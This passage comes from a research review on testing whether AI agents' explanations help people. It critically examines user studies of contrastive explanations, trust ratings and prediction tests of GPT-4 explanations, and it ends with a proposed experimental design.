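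Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for restatements from their other scores, to allow for people who like every explanation. After this adjustment, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. This new result probably arises because the statistical test is more sensitive when it compares three types of explanation instead of four. The adjustment can't have uncovered a hidden preference, because subtracting the same number from a person's two scores doesn't change which one is higher.

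The survey also found that people who thought the robot was more rational gave higher usefulness scores to explanations that stated a belief, a goal or both. The effect was modest. Someone who rated the robot's rationality at the top of the seven-point scale would score belief explanations about five points higher than someone who rated it at the bottom. People who tend to explain events by how a person and their circumstances interact gave higher scores to explanations with both a goal and a belief, which makes sense because these describe both the person and the circumstances. How much people enjoyed difficult thinking made no detectable difference.

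The result for people who felt anxious about the robot is less convincing. After the adjustment, they seemed to find all three types of reason less useful, and Kopecka and colleagues suggest that they may not want to engage with the robot's reasoning. But anxiety had little effect on the original scores for reasons. About three-quarters of the adjusted effect comes from anxious people scoring restatements higher, and that difference wasn't significant on its own. This evidence doesn't yet justify giving anxious users shorter explanations.

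### Contrastive answers against full ones

Winikoff's 2026 survey compared contrastive answers with full ones. He expected people to prefer contrastive answers because they are shorter and answer the kind of question people tend to ask. Of the 161 responses, he excluded 30 that failed at least one attention check, such as a statement that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. He excluded another 27 because their answer to a single question about trust differed too much from their score on the longer trust scale, which left 104 for analysis.

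Each participant read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. Winikoff assigned people at random to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and the reported averages imply that about 35 people remained in each group. After every scenario, participants said whether they trusted the agent and whether it had done what it should. At the end, all of them compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side:

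| Action | Contrastive explanation | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone flies towards a charging station | It wasn't at the charging station | Full |
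| Drone gives supplies to a first responder | It is with the responder and holding supplies it hasn't yet delivered | No significant preference |
| Drone flies towards the supply depot | It isn't holding the supplies and isn't at the depot | No significant preference |

In the cupboard and mixer scenarios, the full explanation mostly added things people could guess, such as that the robot wanted to make pancakes. In the spatula and charging scenarios, the contrastive explanation left out what prompted the action (the first side of the pancake was ready, or the battery was low). Winikoff suggests that people in the spatula scenario had a different alternative in mind from the one his software used, which was to flip the pancake by throwing it. Only two of the six contrastive explanations named the alternative, so in the other four people had to guess which question the robot or drone was answering.

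Trust followed a more consistent pattern. People who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both agents significantly more than those who had seen full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). The median scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Agent | Contrastive explanations | No explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

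The last column gives two values because the paper is inconsistent. When Winikoff compares full explanations with contrastive ones, he gives medians of 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, but when he compares full explanations with giving no explanation, he swaps the two numbers. Both the conference version and the longer version contain this error. The order of the groups is unaffected because full explanations have the lowest median for both agents either way.

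An inconsistency in the scenarios may have contributed to the result for the drone. In the two supply scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but its full explanation mentioned a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanation did not mention that task. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less. The robot's explanations had no such mismatch, so they provide better evidence that contrastive answers increase trust. The exclusions are still a concern, because Winikoff chose which people to remove for inconsistent answers by looking at their answers on trust, which is what he was comparing. He removed 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks.

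Contrastive explanations had fewer clear advantages on the other measures. People didn't rate them significantly higher for quality, and were no more likely to think the level of detail was right. People said they understood the agent's decision better in the mixer scenario (p = 0.041), but with six scenarios, one result this weak could easily occur by chance. They were also more confident that the robot had done what it should in the cupboard and mixer scenarios. The cupboard result was stronger (p = 0.005), with an average of 2.85 for contrastive explanations and 2.34 for full ones, on what seems to be a scale from 1 ("no") to 3 ("yes").

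None of the explanations in this survey contained a valuing, the type of reason that did best in the bus ticket study. People might have trusted a full explanation with valuings more than they trusted these.

### Explaining or saying nothing

In Winikoff's survey, neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation, although most research on explainable agents assumes that an explanation is better than none. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who had seen full explanations were significantly less confident that the agent had done what it should than people who had seen none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation in any scenario.

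In Winikoff's results, full explanations significantly lowered confidence that the agent had acted correctly, compared with giving none. Trust scores were also lower, but not significantly, so the results support a narrower claim than the one in his discussion, that full explanations reduced trust.

He suggests that the full explanations were too long or too complex. But they gave only four reasons each in the spatula and charging scenarios, and seven in the two supply scenarios, where confidence didn't fall significantly, so length can't be the only cause. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before saying whether the agent had acted correctly, people who had seen an explanation judged whether it was complete, satisfying and useful, among other things, while people who had seen none skipped these questions. Looking for faults in an explanation might make people more critical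 of the agent. Yet people who had seen contrastive explanations answered the same questions without a significant loss of confidence, so this can't fully account for the drop either.

Kaptein found a similar effect on what people do. Children followed a system's task suggestions more often when it didn't explain them. The children, aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, used the system for two and a half to three months to help them learn to manage their illness. It set quizzes, gave tips and suggested tasks such as watching a video. Each child alternated between explanations based on beliefs and goals, explanations that used emotions, and no explanations. Kaptein also counted how often the children continued a quiz, asked for another tip or requested an explanation, but detected no other effect of the explanations.

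Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the children already knew much of what the explanations told them. This fits the view behind model reconciliation. The effect appeared on only one measure and went against expectations, so the study needs repeating before anyone removes explanations from a health program. Still, the study is valuable because the children used a real system for months, whereas the adults in Winikoff's survey read about imaginary agents for a few minutes.

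### What a rating measures

Ratings of an explanation partly measure what people think of the agent. In the household robot survey, people who liked the robot more gave higher scores to every type of explanation, including uninformative ones that restated the action, such as "The robot prepared a meal because it prepared a meal." Trust ratings similarly depend on people's existing attitudes. Winikoff and Sidorenko found a moderate correlation (0.46) between people's trust in SAM and their trust in technology generally. In the 2026 survey, the correlations were 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

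Random assignment partly solves this problem, because it spreads enthusiasts and sceptics across the groups. It doesn't help if the question is unclear. To measure trust in SAM, Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people how far they agreed that they trusted it because it could give a relevant explanation. Someone who found the explanation relevant but distrusted SAM would have to disagree, and so would someone who trusted SAM for another reason.

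People's preferences also predict an explanation's effects poorly. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, yet these were the scenarios in which full explanations reduced confidence. Winikoff cites a 2024 study by Amitai and colleagues that found the same gap between preference and effectiveness in a different setting.

People can also feel that they understand an agent without understanding it. In the mixer scenario, the full explanation was that the robot wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer. People who received the shorter version said they understood the decision better, although it contained no extra information. The shorter version may have made the important fact easier to notice. To find out, Winikoff would have had to test what people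 had learned, for example by asking what the robot would do if it had a mixer. He took his question about understanding from a 2020 paper in which Buçinca and colleagues warned that subjective measures can be misleading.

Ratings also can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the agent's actual reasoning. The explanations in the 2026 survey came from a goal-plan tree, but people would have rated them the same if Winikoff had made them up.

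Despite these limits, ratings are a quick way to identify explanations that people find tedious or confusing. Such explanations won't help, however faithful they are, because people will stop reading or asking. For example, the low scores for restatements are enough to rule those out. Researchers can then test the few best candidates in slower and more expensive ways. Winikoff recommends repeated testing with representative users during development. He also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations didn't improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did help people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss, a benefit that satisfaction ratings wouldn't have measured.

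### Whether the trust is deserved

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. In the advertising experiment by Caglar and colleagues, the group that trusted the robot more also avoided fewer advertisements. Winikoff describes his agents as trustworthy, and all six actions were fairly sensible, so he had some reason to count higher trust as a success. But an explanation that made people trust a faulty robot just as much as a sound one would be dangerous, and a survey without a faulty robot can't show whether an explanation has this effect.

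Researchers could instead measure whether trust tracks reliability. They would show some people an agent that usually acts correctly and others an agent that often makes mistakes, and use the same style of explanation for both. With invented numbers, the average trust scores might be:

| Style of explanation | Trust in the reliable agent | Trust in the faulty agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
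| None | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Style A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Style B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Style A earns the most trust, so it would rank first in a survey like Winikoff's. But people who see it are no better at telling the agents apart than people who get no explanation. Style B earns less trust on average because it shows which agent is faulty, which makes it the better explanation for anyone deciding which agent to use.

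Researchers could also replace the trust scale with decisions that have right and wrong answers. In the mock rescue task by Chakraborti and colleagues, participants would have lost points on some maps if they had believed everything the robot told them. A similar test could use a pancake robot whose camera system sometimes registers a pancake as ready when the batter is still wet. If the robot explains that it flipped the pancake because the first side was ready, an observer who can see the wet batter should trust it less. The explanation "I have a spatula" would also be true, but it would not help the observer notice the fault.

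## Whether explanations help people predict an agent

An observer who understands why the pancake robot flips a pancake should be able to predict when it will flip the next one. This is the main argument for testing people's predictions as well as collecting their ratings. Researchers can run the agent in a new case and mark each prediction right or wrong, so the score doesn't depend on how clear the explanation felt.

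A false reason can also lead people to correct predictions, as with the model that cited pay but used seniority, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that someone has understood the agent. A good test therefore includes new cases in which the stated reason and other likely reasons would lead to different actions. It also measures how well people predict without any explanation, because some agents are easy to predict from their behaviour alone.

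### From classifiers to language models

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out much of the method now in use. They studied classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. One sorted movie reviews by whether they were positive, and another sorted people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In *forward simulation*, people studied 16 cases with the classifier's decisions and predicted its decisions on new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new ones again. In *counterfactual simulation*, people saw one case and the classifier's decision, then predicted its decision on an edited version of that case. They did this first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one.

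They also made sure that the classifier was right in half of the test cases and wrong in the rest. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject could score well while ignoring the classifier. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a person who always gives the true answer will predict its decisions correctly 80% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, that person scores only 50%.

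Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation in 39 tests with trained undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. Only two results showed a clear benefit. Explanations that listed the most influential details with weights improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points, and explanations that showed a similar known case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Both estimates had a margin of error of almost 9 points. The researchers made 20 comparisons, counting two ways of grouping the same data, so about one would be significant by chance.

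The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, but higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best rated but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

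*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. It proposed two measures. An explanation has high *precision* if the predictions people draw from it are correct, and high *generality* if it lets them make predictions about many other cases. If the commander's robot says it left the depot because "conditions had changed", the commander can predict almost nothing. If it says the only bridge was down, the commander can predict what it will do at other broken bridges, and the explanation's precision depends on whether those predictions are correct.

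According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the 2023 study tested people's predictions only with explanations, so it could not show how many of the correct predictions people would have made without them. Hong and Roth therefore went back to the two-phase method.

### People predicting GPT-4

Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Most of the volunteers used language models frequently. In the first phase, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. In both phases, they rated their confidence and described how they had reached their guess. Hong and Roth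 stressed that the volunteers should predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

One question was whether someone could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have a different shape and weight and that the game would damage them. The follow-up question was whether they could if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The explanation supports predicting either yes or no, since the modification removes the first objection but not the second.

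There were 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups made in different ways:

| How the follow-up was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changed an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
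| Replaced the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Made a word such as "all" weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

The seven rows with explanations average 63.6%, so the printed total is slightly off. Average confidence rose much more than accuracy. It went from 3.21 out of 5 (a little above "moderately confident") to 4.38 (above "confident"), while people got only about two more predictions right in every hundred.

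Hong and Roth say that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and model judges. Their results don't support this for people, because accuracy fell on one type of question and didn't change on another, and the overall gain was small enough to be due to chance. The changes within each type are even less certain, because each type had only 100 questions.

The gain in confidence is much larger, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. Everyone saw the questions without explanations first, so they had already thought about each one by the second phase. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) argues that the same two-phase design isolates the effect of the explanation. That is true for a language model that starts afresh each time, but not for people who remember the first phase. The written guidelines may also have raised confidence by describing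 the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although the explanation in the example screen covered only the first answer.

The participants' comments show when explanations helped. One participant read that a school lunch program gives free meals to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about who was guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations made predictions worse. One participant changed a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs.

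GPT-4 is also an old model. OpenAI released it in March 2023, nearly three years before Hong and Roth's paper. Newer models may write more informative explanations, and Mayne and colleagues found that recent models' explanations helped other language models predict those models' behavior. But newer explanations may also be more persuasive, which could widen the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. Only a new test on people could show which effect is larger.

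### How many predictions a small gain requires

Researchers can calculate how many predictions they would need to detect a gain from 61.4% to 63.4%. Suppose one group predicts without explanations and a separate group predicts with them. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent predictions needed in each group is:

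n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) / 0.02² ≈ 9,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the gain, which is 0.02. The middle bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance.

If Hong and Roth's totals each rest on 700 predictions (seven types with 100 questions each), a comparison between separate groups of that size would reliably detect only gains of about seven points or more. Under the same assumptions, their two-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to +7 points, so the explanations could have made predictions slightly worse or usefully better.

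Hong and Roth's participants made each prediction twice, however, and such a paired design can need far fewer predictions. Only changed answers affect the difference in scores, which is the share of predictions that explanations corrected minus the share they spoiled. If explanations corrected 6% of predictions and spoiled 4%, the gain would again be two points, but about 2,000 pairs would be enough to detect it. If they corrected 16% and spoiled 14%, detecting the same gain would take about 5,900 pairs. The overall scores don't show how many predictions changed, so they aren't enough to calculate the precision of the paired result.

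In a paired test, where people answer each question before and after seeing an explanation, they may improve simply by seeing the question again. Researchers can measure this effect with a second group that sees every question twice without an explanation.

Both calculations also treat predictions as independent, but one person's predictions tend to resemble each other. If each person makes 50 predictions and the correlation between them is only 0.02, the required number of predictions roughly doubles. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than collecting more answers from the same few volunteers.

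### Finding the sentence that mattered

A person might predict an agent's answer correctly and still be wrong about how the agent reached it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this by asking people which sentence in a model's reasoning text had influenced a later one.

To find the right answers, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Johnson's Debrief tested the features of a situation in a similar way. The models always produced the most probable next word, so random variation couldn't explain the changes.

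DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the texts while solving 15 simple arithmetic problems. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, which had four options and one correct answer each. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and everyone got fewer than half of the answers right. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

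Agreement among participants did not indicate that they were right either. In half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but these choices were right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

One problem shows why the task is so hard. The model has to work out the total distance James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence in the text is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option was an earlier sentence that already gave this length, but the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model instead wrote that it should first find something else.

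The example also shows a limit of the method. The problem states the length of each sprint, so the model could still find it there after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. The test then counts that sentence as having no influence, although a reader could reasonably say that the model was using the information in it. This may be why people scored only 20.9% on Qwen's texts. That score is below chance, which suggests that something drew them to the wrong options. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts.

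The changes were also in the next sentence, not the final answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and dropping a remark such as "let me break this down" may only change the order in which a model works through the same sum. Levy and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can't tell from reading which sentence prompted the next one, but they don't test whether people can identify the facts an answer depends on. For an agent, that test would mean asking people which piece of information would have changed the action if it had been different.

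### Predicting the agent or doing the task better

Explanations can also help people with their own decisions, whether or not they learn anything about the agent. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that estimate how much one member of an online network trusts another, based on the trust ratings between other members. In its user study, 20 volunteers answered 12 such questions, once without help and once with a model's reasoning, from which the researchers had removed the final answer.

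Explanations increased the volunteers' accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. But the researchers marked the volunteers' answers against the real trust ratings, not the model's output. The volunteers knew nothing about the subject beforehand, so the explanations could have taught them how to do the task, and the reasoning may have pointed to the answer even with the last line removed. The study shows that the explanations were useful as advice, but not that the volunteers could predict the model, and its gain isn't comparable with Hong and Roth's two points.

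The difference matters most when the agent is wrong. Suppose a model underestimates how much two people trust each other because it ignores older ratings. Someone who understands this should predict the low estimate but give a higher one as their own answer. Someone who copies the model's reasoning will also predict the low estimate, but will wrongly give it as their own answer too. Both would get the same score on a test that only measures how well they predict the model.

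Explanations can also improve things other than understanding. In the driving study by Omeiza and colleagues, for example, contrastive explanations helped with assigning responsibility but not with understanding. Someone assigning responsibility for a single event needs to know what the car could have done instead, while a passenger deciding whether to ride in the car again needs to know what it will do next. Researchers should therefore choose a measure that matches the decision the explanation is for.

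### Can a model stand in for the people?

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as the predictors. Hong and Roth tested both people and two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised scores by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two points for people.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to answer, which was scored as wrong, but people always had to guess. In one set of questions, GPT-4.1's score rose from 66.0% to 80.9% when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. But it attempted 91.9% of the questions instead of 76.8%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had guessed at random on the questions it skipped, its gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

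The judges also made different predictions from the people. Hong and Roth report that the model judge gave the same answer as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two judges answering "yes" or "no" at random with equal odds would agree 50% of the time. The reported figures match the averages for the weaker judge. The stronger judge's agreement averages 56.6% both with and without explanations, so the more capable model was not a better substitute for people. This isn't surprising, since a model that predicts GPT-4 well will avoid mistakes that people make.

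The study also gives little evidence that the judges can show which explanations help people most, which a judge could do even while disagreeing with people about individual questions. People gained most on questions with added background facts, where both judges gained least from GPT-4's explanations. The human figures are too uncertain to show that the order is reversed, but the judges' results give no good reason to expect people to benefit on the same kinds of questions.

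Language models are more useful for writing the tests. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of three agents that play the same survival game with different aims. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and works out five predictions from it, each specifying a change to the game and what the agent should then do. The researchers' software makes the change and runs the agent, and the prediction is right if the agent behaves as predicted.

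Explanations from a language model with no tools for examining the agent scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were correct. When a program first checked each claim against the agent and removed those that failed the check, 46% of the predictions were correct.

Because the agents have three different aims, general knowledge of the game doesn't reveal which one will leave a monster alone. This makes the game a better test of understanding than a familiar task. Kim and colleagues warn that with familiar problems, such as predicting someone's income, a model can score well by using knowledge of the subject instead of the agent. One weakness of their method is that each explanation produces its own test, so an explanation that makes only a few safe claims may get easier questions than one that describes the agent's strategy. No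 people took part, so the results show whether an explanation implies correct predictions, not whether a person would draw them.

### Specifying what an agent must explain

Before anyone can test an agent's explanations, its developers and users need to agree on what it should be able to explain. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, offer a form for this. A buyer can use it to state requirements or to compare systems. It doesn't produce a total score. It records:

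- **Access:** whether the source code and any training data are available, and whether users can reach the developers and trusted experts in the field
- **Veracity:** whether the reliability of the explanations is low or high, and what the developers did to ensure it
- **General explanations:** whether there is information on how the system works and how well
- **Explanations of particular decisions:** whether they can suit different people, allow further questions, and indicate how confident the system was and how far the reason applies to other cases
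- **Concepts:** whether explanations use beliefs, goals, preferences, values, examples or other terms
- **Questions:** whether the system can answer "why", "why not" and contrastive questions about the past and future, and hypothetical questions such as "what if?"
- **Automation:** whether the system generates its explanations itself or people have to put them together

The veracity entry covers what this report calls faithfulness. It describes an explanation drawn from the decision-making program or its log as highly reliable. If a separate program produces the explanation, the entry says developers should test it, for example by changing the stated reason and checking that the behaviour changes.

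The form would show some differences between the agents in earlier sections. The developers of a BDI agent with a log could enter "high" for veracity and report that the agent explains its actions by its beliefs and goals and answers "why" questions about the past. A language model can respond to every type of question on the list, but its developers would struggle to justify entering "high" for veracity.

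The form has no entry for whether users have understood the explanations in a test. A system could therefore do well on the form and still give its owner an explanation like the cleaning robot's, which cited eight factors for picking up garbage. The European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI, which Winikoff and his co-authors criticize as too general, at least includes a question about whether developers continuously survey users about their understanding. The studies of prediction suggest a more demanding entry, which would record which users the developers tested, on which new cases, and how much better those users predicted the system's behavior with explanations than without.

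### A test that would answer these problems

The following design is a proposal that combines controls from the studies above with others that they lacked.

The test should start with an agent whose real reasons are known, such as a BDI version of the commander's robot. Participants would watch the robot in a series of practice cases and then predict its actions in new ones. Researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

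| Group | What participants read after each practice case | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing beyond what the robot did | Shows how well people predict from behaviour alone |
| Empty explanation | A restatement of the action, as long as a real explanation | Shows whether having something to read raises confidence |
| True reasons | The reasons the robot's program used | Shows whether real reasons improve prediction |
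| Mixed reasons | True reasons in most cases and false ones in the rest | Shows whether people can detect a false reason |

Nobody would see the same case twice, which would avoid the practice effect in Hong and Roth's study. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the robot would make a poor choice in half of the new cases, so people couldn't succeed by working out what they would do themselves.

The false reasons have to be plausible but lead to different predictions from the true ones. Suppose the robot left the depot because the bridge was down, and the false explanation is that its battery was low. One new case would have a low battery and an intact bridge. People who believed the false explanation would expect the robot to leave. If it stayed, they would have evidence that the explanation was false.

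Some cases should involve a change of goal, which none of these prediction studies tested. The robot might take a detour while keeping its goal, put the goal aside, or drop it for good. Participants would predict what it does once engineers repair the bridge. The robot should go back if it put the depot aside until it could get there, but stay where it is if it dropped the depot because it ranks the near road higher. Someone who knows only that the bridge was down can't tell these two cases apart, so this would test whether people need all four parts of an explanation of a change of mind.

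The researchers would measure three things. The first is the share of predictions that are correct. The second is whether participants' confidence matches their accuracy. Participants would give their confidence as a percentage, and those who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. The third is how well participants in the mixed group can tell real reasons from false ones. After seeing the new cases, they would look back at each explanation and judge whether it was the real reason. Their score would be the share of false reasons they identified minus the share of true reasons they wrongly rejected, so someone who rejected every explanation would score zero.

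The test doesn't need to be very large if researchers decide beforehand that only a fairly large gain matters. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 350 independent predictions per group, or about 35 people per group if each person made 20 predictions with a correlation of 0.05 between them. Under the same assumptions, detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 145 people per group. These numbers are for comparing two groups on prediction alone. Making several comparisons or analyzing the goal changes separately would require more people.

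A second round could use an agent built on a language model. The researchers wouldn't know its real reasons in advance, so they would first rerun each decision many times with one fact changed and keep only the cases where the change clearly altered what the agent did. They could then show participants the agent's own explanations and test whether people notice when an explanation leaves out that fact.
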